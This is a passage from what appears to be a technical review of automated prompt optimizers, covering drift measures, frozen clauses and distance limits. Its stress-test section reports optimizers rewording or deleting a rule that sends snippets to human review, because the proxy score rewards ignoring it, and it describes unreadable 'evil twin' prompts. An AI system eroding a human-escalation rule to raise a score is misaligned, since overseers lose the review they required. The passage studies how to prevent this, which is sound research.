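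Swapping the two prompts in Wahi's formula can change the result. Suppose the assistant promised the money in 0.1% of its replies to refund requests with the old prompt, and does so in 10% with the new one. If we count only whether a reply contains a promise, the formula gives 0.37. With the prompts swapped, it gives only 0.10, because most of the old replies are still quite likely under the new prompt. Wahi's direction is therefore more sensitive to bad behavior that used to be rare.

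To estimate the divergence, one samples outputs with one prompt and checks how probable each would have been with the other. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, did this in the swapped direction. They sampled n outputs y from the original prompt p* and compared them with a candidate prompt p:

$$\hat d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log P(y_i\mid p^{*})-\log P(y_i\mid p)\Big]$$

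The method needs the probability that the model assigns to a given text, which providers of closed models often don't reveal. Teams that use such models have to rely on rougher comparisons, such as the semantic distance between outputs.

Melamed and colleagues used the formula to search for prompts that behave like a given original. They took 100 ordinary instructions and sampled 100 responses to each from the open model Vicuna-7B. GPT-4 then guessed each instruction from the responses, and a search program changed the guess token by token to lower the divergence. For "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI", GPT-4 guessed "What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?", which had a divergence of 14.0. The search produced a jumble of English fragments, Cyrillic letters and symbols with a divergence of 4.3. The optimized prompt had a lower divergence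 than GPT-4's guess for 92 of the 100 instructions.

Many of these "evil twins" also worked on other models. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top rating to 75 of 100 responses from Gemini Pro, but only 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. The comparison with GPT-4's guesses at the prompts is somewhat unfair to readable prompts, since GPT-4 never saw the originals and sometimes missed a detail, such as the number in "Name two ways to aerate soil." Even so, the experiment showed that text no person can read may produce much the same behavior as a clear instruction, though it would score as badly drifted on every measure of wording or meaning.

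Behavioral divergence doesn't distinguish improvement from damage. GEPA's gains on HotpotQA, for example, required the model to behave differently. Divergence can also increase when a paraphrase preserves the intent but shifts the model's outputs, as *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025) describes.

Measured drift also depends heavily on the test inputs. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) compares the outputs of models running on original, cloned and unrelated prompts. The choice of prompt explained about 43% of the variation in output similarity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that a model can work through in many styles. On MMLU, where many questions have one standard answer, it explained less than 2%. A team that tested a major rewrite only on questions like MMLU's could conclude that it had changed nothing.

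Averaging over inputs hides rare cases in the same way. If only one conversation in a thousand concerns an electrical fault, completely reversing the electrical rule adds just a thousandth of its effect on those conversations to the average.

### Compliance with each clause

The most direct test is to give the model cases that trigger a particular contract clause and count how often it complies. For clause c with n trigger cases,

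$$C_c(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{the output for } x_i \text{ satisfies } c\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the output complies and 0 if it does not. On the shop's 30 refund conversations, the assistant complies every time with the seed prompt. The table sets invented but plausible compliance counts for the two edited versions beside the earlier measures. The semantic distances are those of Cao's polar bear sentences, from the model with the widest gap.

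| Measure | "Never" becomes "Always" | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (0 = same text) | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| Lexical overlap (1 = same words) | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Semantic distance (0 = same meaning) | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Refund conversations that comply | 2 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Only the compliance count identifies the reversal as the harmful edit.

Measuring drift requires test cases chosen or built for the purpose. In Han and Kim's experiment, the instruction to write "UNANSWERABLE" could never apply during optimization, because every training and validation question had an answer. To test it, they took 150 HotpotQA questions and removed the paragraphs that contained the evidence.

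Han and Kim also compared the two prompts case by case. A new violation is a case where the old prompt complied and the new one doesn't, and a repair is the reverse:

$$\text{net regression}=\frac{\text{new violations}-\text{repairs}}{\text{all test cases}}$$

A model can give different outputs to an identical prompt, so they ran the seed prompt twice and compared the two runs to see how much of this could be random variation. New violations appeared in at most 0.7% of cases for any rule.

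The measure detected regressions that a search of the prompt text would have missed. In 27 of the 61 cases where a requirement's key phrase survived optimization, there was still regression. But the counts are easy to misread. Of 1,110 new violations of the citation rule, 1,092 came from responses that the token limit had cut off before the answer. Among responses that a program could read, the net regression was within three percentage points of zero. Because a single upstream fault had looked like several broken rules, Han and Kim recommend breaking such counts down before interpreting them.

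Finding no violations in a few test cases is weak evidence that a prompt is faithful. If the assistant broke the refund rule in 5% of refund conversations, a test with 30 of them would still show no violation about 21% of the time. High compliance also means little when breaking the clause would not improve the score. In the stress test by Acharya and colleagues, for example, the model was more accurate when it obeyed the ban on written reasoning.

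Checking some clauses requires judgment. A program can verify that a reply ends with a status line, but a person or an LLM judge has to decide whether a reply promises a refund, and their errors affect the count.

### Comparisons with human judgment

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested any of the six measures against people's judgments of whether an optimizer's rewrite kept the author's intent. The nearest evidence concerns other kinds of text.

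*VEILED-SH* (2026) describes a dataset of prompts that language models rewrote from forum posts about self-harm. Two of the study's authors reviewed 270 rewrites that had passed automated quality checks. They estimated that 10.1% failed to preserve the severity of the original post, a change the checks had evidently missed. But the two reviewers agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.32 on the 90 prompts both had read, so their judgments are a shaky standard for calibrating a measure.

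*Conversational User-AI Intervention* (Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to measure how well rewritten prompts preserved the user's intent. The researchers rated 100 language-model rewrites of prompts from real chatbot conversations that had left users dissatisfied. On a three-point scale, 74% of the rewrites strongly preserved the intent, 21% somewhat and 5% less than that. Rewrites that only improved structure or brevity mostly kept the intent. Among software questions, rewrites that preserved intent less well tended to add specifics or spell out a goal. This is relevant to prompt optimizers, which also add details that the author never wrote. However, the raters had not written the original prompts, and the study did not compare their ratings of intent with an automated measure.

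The closest evidence on using similarity in wording or embeddings to measure drift is discouraging. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares automated similarity metrics with human ratings of how faithfully a model's answers matched expert-approved reference answers. The metrics explained less than 2% of the variation in the ratings. The study tested answers rather than prompts, and similarity may work better on short instructions. Still, there is little evidence that a similarity threshold protects intent.

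### Intent that nobody wrote down

All six measures compare the evolved prompt with a text or a set of test cases, and the task intent may not be in either. For example, adding the earlier line that told customers refunds usually arrive within five working days deletes none of the seed's clauses, so a judge checking them one by one would find them all. The assistant still solves every case it solved before, and a compliance test that looks for explicit promises would also pass the line.

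A clause-by-clause test also misses behavior that nobody specified because it was already happening. Such a test of Gupta and colleagues' original prompt would not have covered the customer-data lookup, which no clause required.

The measures can also penalize an improvement. If an optimizer adds the exception for smoking appliances to the shop's electrical rule, the wording moves away from the seed, a strict judge reports a changed rule, and compliance with the original clause falls. Someone at the shop has to recognize that the new version is closer to what they meant.

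## Does freezing part of a prompt protect it?

A team can measure drift after an optimizer has changed a prompt. If the team knows beforehand which clauses must be kept, it can also try to prevent the optimizer from changing them. The simplest way is to tell the optimizer not to change those clauses, and the strictest is to design the search so that no edit can alter them.

### Asking the optimizer to preserve the task

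Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tested an optimizer that gave GPT-4o mini the current prompt, some questions the model had answered wrongly with it, and an instruction to revise the prompt while preserving the task and output format. Nothing in the optimizer enforced that instruction. After at most three rounds, the chosen prompts averaged 74.0% to 74.25% accuracy on six sets of 200 test questions, compared with 74.5% for the original prompts. The study measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether the rewrites kept the task and format.

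The output format is worth protecting because a careless rewrite of it can lower even the score the optimizer is trying to raise. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026), small open models revised their own instructions after seeing one of their failures. When the instructions contained no planted wrong rules, the revisions lowered the score, mostly because the models rewrote the line that controls response length and format.

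A more targeted request tells the model which parts to keep. SAPO, an optimizer that Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Monolithic to Modular*, divides a prompt into four segments: role, context, tasks and output format. In each round, a language model uses the five best and five worst results to label segments as strong or weak. It then writes new versions, with instructions to preserve the strong segments and revise the weak ones. SAPO had the highest average score across five benchmarks, with 0.819 on GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.779 for the runner-up) and 0.828 on GPT-4o mini (0.772 for the runner-up). But Kulin and colleagues do not report how often the strong segments stayed unchanged.

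The labels also depend on the proxy score. The appliance shop's refund conversations count as failures when the assistant handles them correctly, so they would be among the worst results. The model would then probably label the segment with the refund rule as weak and rewrite it.

### Fixed sections with editable text

*Modular Prompt Optimization* (Sharma and Henley, 2026) fixes the structure of the prompt, so every version has the same five sections in the same order: system role, relevant context, task details, constraints and output format. In each round, a critic model receives the whole prompt and suggests improvements to one section at a time. The optimizer appends the suggestions to that section, and another model call merges the old and new text and removes repetition.

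Only the headings are protected. The constraints section goes through the same critique and merging as the others, so a language model could drop or reword a rule in any round. The merging model should remove only redundant content, but it could easily cut "Never promise a refund" as redundant next to "Pass refund requests to the refunds team."

The fixed structure improved accuracy. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, with two small open models, the method beat an unoptimized prompt with the same sections by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. TextGrad, which rewrites the prompt as a whole, scored within a point of the unoptimized prompt. Sharma and Henley did not check whether optimization preserved the constraints.

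### Blocks that no edit can reach

Acharya and colleagues build the protection into the search. Their framework, SPLICE, treats a prompt as a sequence of m blocks. Each block i has a set 𝒱ᵢ of allowed texts, called variants, which always includes the text from the seed prompt. A version of the prompt consists of one variant for each block and an order for the blocks, so the search space is

$$\mathcal{X}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal{V}_i\Big)\times\Pi$$

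where Π is the set of allowed orders. A single edit either replaces one block's variant with another or changes the order. A frozen block has only one variant, the seed text, so there is nothing to replace it with.

Suppose the shop treats each of the five lines of its prompt as a block, fixes their order, and freezes the refund rule, the electrical rule and the status line. If each block had ten variants and none were frozen, the optimizer could choose from 100,000 prompts. With three blocks frozen, it can choose from 100, all of which contain the three frozen lines word for word.

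In each round of SPLICE, a critique model reviews results on a batch of training examples and comments on what works and what fails in each editable block. A proposal model then writes new variants of those blocks, and SPLICE scores the resulting prompts on validation examples and keeps the best. Ordinary code assembles each prompt and inserts the frozen text, so the text survives even if the proposal model ignores its instructions. This would have preserved both the rubric and the tax rules that PROCTOR's optimizer removed. But a frozen block can still move to a less prominent place in the prompt unless the team also fixes the order of the blocks.

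Engineers could freeze text in several tools before SPLICE. TextGrad and the AdalFlow library let them split a prompt into variables and turn off optimization for some. GEPA and DSPy, a framework for building programs out of language-model calls, rewrite instructions and examples but leave the scaffold of input and output fields alone. AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs, changes only the code that a user has marked. SPLICE lets users freeze any section of a prompt, and Acharya and colleagues also derive a limit on how much freezing can lower the score.

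### The price of freezing

Freezing a block can lower the best achievable score, because the best prompt might have needed a different text there. The bound on this loss is

$$F^{*}(x_{\text{all}})-F^{*}(x_{\text{mut}})\;\le\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{frozen}}\;\max_{v}\Big[F^{*}\big(x_0[i:=v]\big)-F^{*}(x_0)\Big]$$

F* is the average score over every input the prompt might receive. The left side compares x_all, the best prompt with every block editable, with x_mut, the best prompt that keeps the frozen blocks. On the right, x₀ is the seed, and x₀[i := v] is the seed with variant v in block i, so the bracket is the gain from changing only one frozen block. The bound adds up the best such gain for each frozen block and divides the sum by γ, the submodularity ratio.

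The submodularity ratio describes how much edits help one another. Let g(A) be the gain over the seed from making a set A of block edits. Then

$$\gamma=\min_{L,\,S}\;\frac{\sum_{e\in S}\big[g(L\cup\{e\})-g(L)\big]}{g(L\cup S)-g(L)}$$

where L is a set of edits already made and S a set of further edits that would raise the score. The numerator adds up what the edits in S gain one at a time, and the denominator is what they gain together. If two edits gain 0.01 and 0.02 separately but 0.0375 together, their ratio is 0.03/0.0375, or 0.8. The submodularity ratio is the lowest such value over all combinations. It is 0 if some edits are useless alone but valuable together.

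So if γ is 0.8 and the best possible gains in two frozen blocks are 0.01 and 0.02, freezing them forfeits at most

$$\frac{0.01+0.02}{0.8}=0.0375$$

or 3.75 points on a 100-point scale. With γ at 0.2, the limit would be 15 points.

The proof has three steps:

1. Take the best prompt from the unrestricted search and put the seed text back into the frozen blocks. The restricted search could have reached this prompt, so its best result is at least as good. The loss is therefore no more than the joint gain of the edits that were just undone.
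2. By the definition of γ, this joint gain is at most the sum of the separate gains divided by γ.
3. These separate gains apply to a prompt whose other blocks are already optimized. The proof assumes that editing a frozen block would gain no more there than in the seed, which allows the gains to be measured on the seed.

The last assumption may not hold in practice. If the optimizer rewrote the shop's opening line to encourage the assistant to settle every request itself, removing the refund rule might gain more than it would have with the original line.

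Nobody can yet calculate the bound for a real prompt, because Acharya and colleagues have no way to estimate γ. Since the ratio is a minimum over all combinations of edits, an exact value for the shop's five blocks with ten variants each would require scores for all 100,000 prompts. Those scores would also have to be very precise, since a prompt's measured accuracy on 300 examples has a standard error of up to about 3 points, which is larger than the gains in the worked example. The combinations also include edits to the frozen blocks, whose possible variants are unknown because the search never writes any. A team could unfreeze the contract in an offline experiment, but it would see only the variants that one search produced.

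The bound still supports the general point that freezing text lowers the score only slightly when rewriting that text would gain little. But the score is a proxy. If the only way to gain points from a clause is to break it, the prompt's author would not regret losing those points.

### The contract stress test

Acharya and colleagues built a test that rewards breaking the contract. The task, SST-5, is to sort movie-review snippets into five sentiment classes. The model was gemma-3-27b-it, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. They added a seven-clause contract to the prompt that, among other things, specified a tool's input format, required a single JSON object with no surrounding text, and prohibited the model from writing out its reasoning.

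The test centered on a clause, POLICY-1, that begins "If the snippet mentions 'film' or 'movie', do not classify it." The model had to output the label ESCALATE instead, so that a person would review the snippet. The rule applied to 26% of the examples, but the proxy score gave credit only for correct sentiment labels, so correct escalations scored zero. Obeying the rule would therefore lower a perfect classifier's score from 100% to 74%.

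A second, contract-aware score gave credit for escalating the right snippets and none for classifying them. The optimizer had no access to this score. A model that escalated everything would also do poorly, scoring only about 26%.

The model also had to be able to follow the clause. With the unoptimized seed prompt, it escalated 96.5% of the test snippets that it should have. An earlier candidate for the test, a rule to abstain when uncertain, had no measurable effect on the model. Violations of POLICY-1 trigger no error, because a sentiment label looks like normal output.

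The researchers ran four versions of the same optimizer three times each, changing only how it treated the contract. One version froze the contract, one made its blocks editable, one treated the whole prompt as a single editable text, as most optimizers do, and one made the blocks editable but added an instruction not to edit the contract. The table shows what happened to POLICY-1 in all the prompts the search tried, and the average results of the prompts it finally returned.

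| Treatment of the contract | Prompts with POLICY-1 word for word | Proxy score (validation) | Contract-aware score (test) | Correct escalations (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 456 of 456 | 49.3 | 58.5 | 66.8% |
| Editable blocks | 6 of 336 | 59.8 | 41.4 | 0.0% |
| One editable text | 44 of 372 | 59.4 | 41.6 | 0.1% |
| Editable, with "do not edit" | 111 of 408 | 58.9 | 40.2 | 1.4% |

The three editable versions scored about 10 points higher than the frozen one on the proxy score but about 17 points lower on the contract-aware score. They were not better at the underlying task. On snippets that POLICY-1 does not cover, the frozen version classified about 55.5% correctly and the version with editable blocks about 56.2%.

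Almost all of the accuracy lost by freezing came from obeying the rule. Escalating 66.8% of the affected 26% of snippets, instead of classifying them with about 56% accuracy, should lower overall accuracy by 0.26 × 0.668 × 0.56, or 9.7 points. The measured difference between the frozen and editable blocks was 10.5 points. Acharya and colleagues compare this loss with the 26 points that a perfect classifier could gain by ignoring the rule, but a classifier with 56% accuracy could gain only about 15.

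The instruction not to edit the contract changed how the optimizer treated POLICY-1. With editable blocks and no instruction, the search deleted the clause from 223 of 336 prompts and kept its exact wording in only 2%. With the instruction, it never deleted the clause and kept the exact wording in 27%. But it paraphrased the clause in the other 73%, and with the final prompts the model escalated only 1.4% of the snippets it should have. One reason is that only the model that writes the edits receives the instruction. The selection step compares scores, so it is more likely to keep a paraphrase that makes the model escalate less.

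The version with one editable text reworded POLICY-1 in 316 of its 372 prompts and deleted it in only 12, yet the model escalated just 0.1% of the snippets it should have. A team that only checked whether a prompt still mentioned the rule would have approved most of these prompts.

### How edits elsewhere weaken a frozen clause

Freezing preserved every word of POLICY-1 in all 456 prompts, but correct escalations fell from 96.5% with the seed prompt to 66.8%. The clause, the model and the test snippets stayed the same and only the editable blocks changed, so those edits are the most natural explanation. The result resembles Han and Kim's, where the key phrases survived but the model broke the format rule more often.

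An optimizer doesn't need to touch a clause to work against it. Suppose the shop freezes its refund rule. The optimizer can still add the line about refunds arriving within five working days to another block. In the stress test, the process probably ran roughly like this:

1. The model correctly escalates a snippet, and the proxy score counts the answer as wrong.
2. The critique model sees a failure and looks for ways to fix it in the editable blocks.
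3. The proposal model writes new text for these blocks, perhaps a line telling the model to choose one of the five sentiment labels every time.
4. If the new text makes the model escalate less often, the proxy score rises and the search keeps the new prompt.

A drop in correct escalations from 96.5% to 66.8% would raise the proxy score by about 4 points, even if the model got no better at judging sentiment. That is more than SPLICE's 2.9-point lead over the best competing optimizer with this model on the same task.

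Some of SPLICE's other results show how a rule in one block can come to conflict with a rule in another. The seed prompt for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, has an output-format section that requires "a single number" at the end. In the optimized prompt, the role section also requires the answer to always be a whole number. This is presumably harmless on GSM8K, but on a problem whose answer is 2.5, the model would have to choose between the two instructions.

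Acharya and colleagues did not identify which edits weakened POLICY-1, and they list this as an open problem. A new instruction may have contradicted the clause, or a longer or more demanding prompt may have drawn the model's attention away from it. Research on fixed instructions offers some support for both explanations.

In *Prompt Segmentation and Annotation Optimisation*, Prasad, Gerschwitz and colleagues (2026) split questions into three segments and added a label such as "important" or "not important" to each, leaving the original words unchanged. On questions that GPT-4o often got wrong, accuracy rose from 29.4% to 58.8% when they used the best of 27 label combinations for each question. Picking the best of 27 exaggerates the effect, and the experiment measured whether answers were right, not whether the model followed rules. But it suggests that a few words beside a sentence can change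 how a model uses it. An optimizer could leave the refund rule intact and write "The following rule is less important" in front of it.

The experiments in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) fit the second explanation better. They combined formatting rules with a separate task, such as solving GSM8K problems, and models followed the rules less often than when the rules stood alone. Models did better when the prompt explicitly reminded them of the rule than when it mentioned the rule in passing, and the advantage grew as the other task became harder. If the same thing happened to POLICY-1, a reminder near the end of the prompt might recover some of the lost compliance. The reminder would have to be frozen too, since the optimizer would have the same incentive to remove it.

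However, extra text doesn't always weaken a rule. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026), Claude models wrote code in 1,650 sessions with a configuration file that contained a rule to start every function with a particular comment. McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule and the number of files. In some sessions, a second file contained a rule against putting such comments inside functions. None of these changes had a detectable effect on how often the models followed the original rule, although the evidence for no effect is stronger for length and contradiction than for position and number of files. The study could reliably detect a change of 15 percentage points, half the size of the drop in the stress test.

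The difference may come from the Claude models being much stronger than gemma-3-27b-it, or from how the prompts were selected. Following the comment rule had no downside for the Claude models, and McMillan wrote the surrounding text without regard to whether it weakened the rule. In the stress test, the search tried hundreds of prompts and kept the ones that scored well, and weakening the rule was one way to score well.

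A fairly small experiment could narrow this down by restoring the editable blocks of an optimized prompt to their seed text, one at a time, and measuring correct escalations after each change. If a single block accounted for most of the drop, reading its optimized text would show whether the optimizer had added a contradiction. Running the optimizer with the contract-aware score would test the role of selection, because the main remaining threat to the clause would then be the longer prompt.

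### What the stress test leaves uncertain

It is unclear whether optimizing around the frozen clause was worthwhile. The published results include no contract-aware score for the seed prompt. Since that prompt led to 96.5% correct escalations, it would have beaten the frozen version's 58.5 if the model had classified more than about 45% of the other snippets correctly. In a separate set of SST-5 runs, an unoptimized seed prompt reached 56.2% on the test set. If the unoptimized contract prompt did about as well, it would have scored higher than all four optimized versions.

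The test also covers only one task, one fairly small model and one clause that lowers the score, with three runs per version. The share of correct escalations with the frozen clause varied across runs, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so another model or task could easily give a very different figure than 66.8%. McMillan's results suggest that newer models may keep following a frozen rule more reliably. But a model that follows instructions more strictly may also do so with the optimizer's new instructions, including ones that undercut the rule.

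POLICY-1 is also unusually easy to check, because a program can search for two words. A rule such as the shop's ban on promising refunds leaves more room for interpretation, so text elsewhere in the prompt may do more to change how the model interprets it. The compliance figures cover only POLICY-1. No version of the optimizer changed the text of the tool, safety and output rules, but it is unknown whether the model followed them as well as before.

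Those unchanged clauses are the best evidence that freezing often barely lowers the score. The optimizer could have rewritten them in three of the four versions but never did, presumably because changing them wouldn't have raised the score. Acharya and colleagues argue that teams should freeze such clauses anyway, since they can't know in advance which ones will lower the score when frozen.

That advice assumes the seed's wording is right. If the shop freezes its electrical rule, the optimizer can no longer correct the sentence that forbids telling a customer to unplug a smoking toaster. It could add the exception in another block, but then the prompt would contain two conflicting rules about electrical faults. Freezing also can't protect a requirement the prompt never stated, such as the customer-data lookup at Nubank.

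## Do limits on how far the text may move keep it on task?

Freezing protects only the clauses that a team has chosen to freeze. A limit on distance covers the whole prompt, on the assumption that a text close to the seed still asks for the same thing. The limit can be a soft penalty, which lowers a version's score in proportion to its distance from the seed, or a hard cap, which rejects every version beyond a fixed distance:

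$$\text{soft: }\max_{p}\; s(p)-\lambda\, d(p_0,p)\qquad\qquad \text{hard: }\max_{p}\; s(p)\;\text{ subject to }\; d(p_0,p)\le\delta$$

Here, s is the score of prompt p, d is its distance from the seed p₀, λ is the penalty per unit of distance, and δ is the maximum distance allowed.

The edit that lets the appliance shop's assistant promise a refund once it has looked up the order adds six words, so the edit distance for the whole prompt is 6/73, or 0.08. It raises the score by 0.12. A hard cap of 0.05 would reject the edit, while a soft penalty would reject it only if λ were above about 1.5. But even a tiny penalty would reject the faithful paraphrase of the refund rule, which changes more of the text and doesn't raise the score.

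### A soft penalty during training

Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-DPO*, use a soft penalty for image prompts. Their optimizer is a language model that learns to rewrite what a user types, so that an image generator draws a picture people like better. From "Realistic robotic spider poster", for example, it produced "Realistic robotic spider poster, highly detailed, digital art by.", with a stray last word. The training works as follows:

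1. A language model writes candidate rewrites for 50,000 prompts.
2. The image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 draws a picture from each candidate.
3. ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, scores the pictures. The scores decide which candidate in a pair is the winner and which is the loser.
4. An embedding model measures the semantic distance between the original prompt and the winner.
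5. Training raises the probability of winners relative to losers, but pairs whose winner has moved far from the original count for less.

Without the distance weighting, this is direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The weighted loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{-\alpha\, d_{\text{sem}}(x,y_w)}\;\log\sigma(\Delta_\theta)\Big],\qquad \Delta_\theta=\beta\,\log\frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)},\qquad r(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

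where x is the original prompt, y_w the winner, y_l the loser, π_θ the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. The ratio r(y) is how many times as likely the model is to write y as it was before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. The new part is the exponential weight, whose strength α sets. With α at 8, a winner at distance 0.1 from the original keeps 45% of its influence, and one at distance 0.3 keeps 9%.

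The table shows results from the 2025 preprint, which covers two rewriting models and 200 prompts from each of three collections. A higher CLIP score indicates a better match between a picture and a text.

| Rewriting model | Test prompts | Original prompt | DPO | Sem-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | COCO | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.262 |
| Qwen-1.5B | DiffusionDB | 0.260 | 0.248 | 0.263 |
| Qwen-1.5B | Lexica | 0.268 | 0.255 | 0.273 |
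| GPT-2 | COCO | 0.260 | 0.240 | 0.264 |
| GPT-2 | DiffusionDB | 0.260 | 0.243 | 0.253 |
| GPT-2 | Lexica | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.260 |

DPO's rewrites matched worse than the original prompts in all six rows, and Sem-DPO's weighting recovered most or all of the loss. Sem-DPO's gain over DPO was 2% to 10%, somewhat less than the 8% to 12% reported in the abstract. With GPT-2, the original prompts matched better than Sem-DPO's rewrites on two of the three collections. Sem-DPO also beat DPO on both measures of human preference in every row, so staying close to the original did not reduce quality here.

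The evidence on meaning is partly circular, because Mohamed and colleagues appear to use CLIP embeddings both to compute the weight and to test whether meaning was kept. The preprint reports no human ratings of whether the pictures kept the user's meaning. A stronger penalty did not always preserve more of it. The CLIP score peaked at about 0.272 with α at 4, slipped to 0.270 at 8 and fell to 0.266 at 15, where the preference scores also worsened. With α at 15, a winner at distance 0.2 keeps only 5% of its influence, so the model has few examples to learn from.

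Mohamed and colleagues also give an analytical bound. Let e(x) and e(y) be the embeddings of the original and the rewritten prompt, and E(G(y)) the embedding of the picture that the generator draws from y. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert e(x)-E(G(y))\rVert\;\le\;\lVert e(x)-e(y)\rVert+\lVert e(y)-E(G(y))\rVert\;\le\;\lVert e(x)-e(y)\rVert+\varepsilon$$

if the picture never lies further than ε from its own prompt. The picture can therefore stray from the user's request by at most the drift of the prompt plus the generator's error.

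This is true of any rewrite, including one from plain DPO. The proof doesn't limit the first term, the drift of the prompt itself. The weight reduces the influence of drifted examples in training, but it isn't applied to what the trained model writes afterwards. The abstract's claim that Sem-DPO keeps prompts within a "provably bounded neighborhood" of the original therefore goes further than the proof. The bound also relies on embeddings, which handle negation poorly, so a prompt could reverse a request and still count as close.

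### Hard caps on each rewrite

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *POaaS*, set hard caps for a different setting, in which a small language model on a phone or similar device answers a user's question. Before the model sees the question, up to three specialist models may edit it. The Cleaner fixes typos, the Paraphraser improves clarity, and the Fact-Adder puts up to three short facts in front. Ordinary code then measures the drift between the original x and the edited version x′:

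$$D(x,x')=1-\big(0.5\,S_{\text{seq}}+0.3\,S_{\text{gram}}+0.2\,S_{\text{word}}\big)$$

S_seq reflects the share of characters in matching stretches, S_gram the overlap in three-character and two-word sequences, and S_word the overlap in vocabulary, with words like "the" counting less. Drift rises by up to 0.2 if the edit loses more than a fifth of the original's numbers, quotations, names and addresses. On clean input, POaaS rejects a Cleaner edit if its drift is above 0.15, a Paraphraser edit if its drift is above 0.08, and any edit if its drift is above 0.18. It also rejects a result more than 2.4 times as long as the original. If no edit passes, POaaS leaves the question unchanged.

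By this formula, changing "Never promise a refund" to "Always promise a refund" in the shop's prompt gives a drift of about 0.03, well under the strictest cap. The faithful paraphrase of the same rule gives about 0.21, which exceeds every cap. POaaS also has a guard model that rejects paraphrases that change the meaning, and only that model could stop the reversal.

The drift cap also makes the length cap nearly redundant. An edit that only adds to the text reaches a drift of 0.18 once the text has grown by roughly 30%. The length cap could matter only if the added facts are exempt from the drift check, and Shim and colleagues don't make clear whether they are.

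POaaS also has a rule meant to leave good prompts alone. It rates each prompt for typos, completeness, fluency and clarity, and computes overall quality as one minus the worst shortfall. It skips editing if quality is above 0.75 and the typo score is below 0.20. Shim and colleagues deliberately prefer missing a small improvement to spoiling a sound prompt. But with their published penalties, the shortfalls in completeness, fluency and clarity can never exceed 0.15, so any prompt with a typo score below 0.20 would be skipped, however vague it is. This is hard to reconcile with their results, because most of the gain on clean prompts came from adding facts.

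POaaS, which caps how far a prompt may drift from the original, raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy on three sets of reasoning questions from 63.7% to 66.0%. With 10% of the words randomly deleted, it raised accuracy from 45.8% to 52.8%. EvoPrompt, OPRO and PromptWizard all lowered accuracy on clean prompts, to between 48.8% and 59.8%. However, these optimizers had to use the same small model to write their prompts, and they added about 2,800 to 4,200 tokens to each question, compared with 48 for POaaS. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether POaaS did better because of its drift cap or because it added less text.

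The ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, also don't show what the limits contributed, because Shim and colleagues never removed the drift cap, the length cap or the rule for skipping good prompts. Removing the Fact-Adder shrank the gain on clean prompts from 2.3 to 0.5 points, and removing the Cleaner shrank the gain on damaged prompts from 7.0 to 0.6 points.

### Limits on each step

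Sem-DPO and POaaS both measure distance from the user's original text, while optimizers that work in rounds have usually limited how far each version can move from the previous one.

In *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to limit edits by telling the optimizing model, "You are allowed to change up to s words in the original prompt". They tried limits of 5, 10 and 15 words and no limit. The best setting raised validation accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 92% to 95% and made no difference on another. They left the limit out of PE2, their final optimizer, and noted that language models have trouble meeting exact word counts.

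In *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe GPO, an optimizer that starts with a generous limit and reduces it along a cosine curve to about a fifth of its starting value. On four reasoning tasks, with three pairings of optimizing and answering models, this raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points compared with no limit, while a fixed limit raised it by about half a point.

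Even so, the limit did little to preserve the seed. On school math problems, GPO started from "Let's think step by step." The first new version, "Plan your steps carefully.", shares no exact word with it, and after 12 steps the prompt was a 34-word instruction to plan meticulously. Losing this seed matters little because it had so little content. But GPO enforces its limit only by asking the optimizing model to stay within it, and even a small allowance for changes makes it easy to replace a five-word prompt completely.

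More recent optimizers enforce the limit in a separate step. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) edits a document of instructions for an agent. In each round it ranks the proposed additions, deletions and replacements and applies only the top few. Yang and colleagues report that this works better than unrestricted rewriting. Their explanation is mainly that the optimizer can't learn from its record of which edits helped or failed if successive versions differ too much. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) lowers the limit from four edits per round to two, but exempts the first update so that the optimizer can write a full prompt. Later versions therefore stay near that first rewrite, however far it is from the seed.

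A limit on each step says little about the total. Suppose that each of 20 steps replaces a random 10% of the words. The share of original words that survive is

$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

so the shop's 67-word prompt would keep about eight of them. Five steps would leave 59% and ten steps 35%. If the allowance shrank along a cosine curve from 10% to 2%, as in GPO, about 29% would survive 20 steps. Real edits are not random, and an optimizer may keep revising the same few lines. The number of accepted steps also matters, and SkillOpt's final documents contained only one to four accepted edits.

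Accumulated edits can lower the score too. In *SkillGrad* (2026), accuracy on spreadsheet tasks declined after the tenth update, which the paper attributes to later edits starting to trade off against earlier general rules. This evidence is a single curve on one benchmark, and it covers only accuracy.

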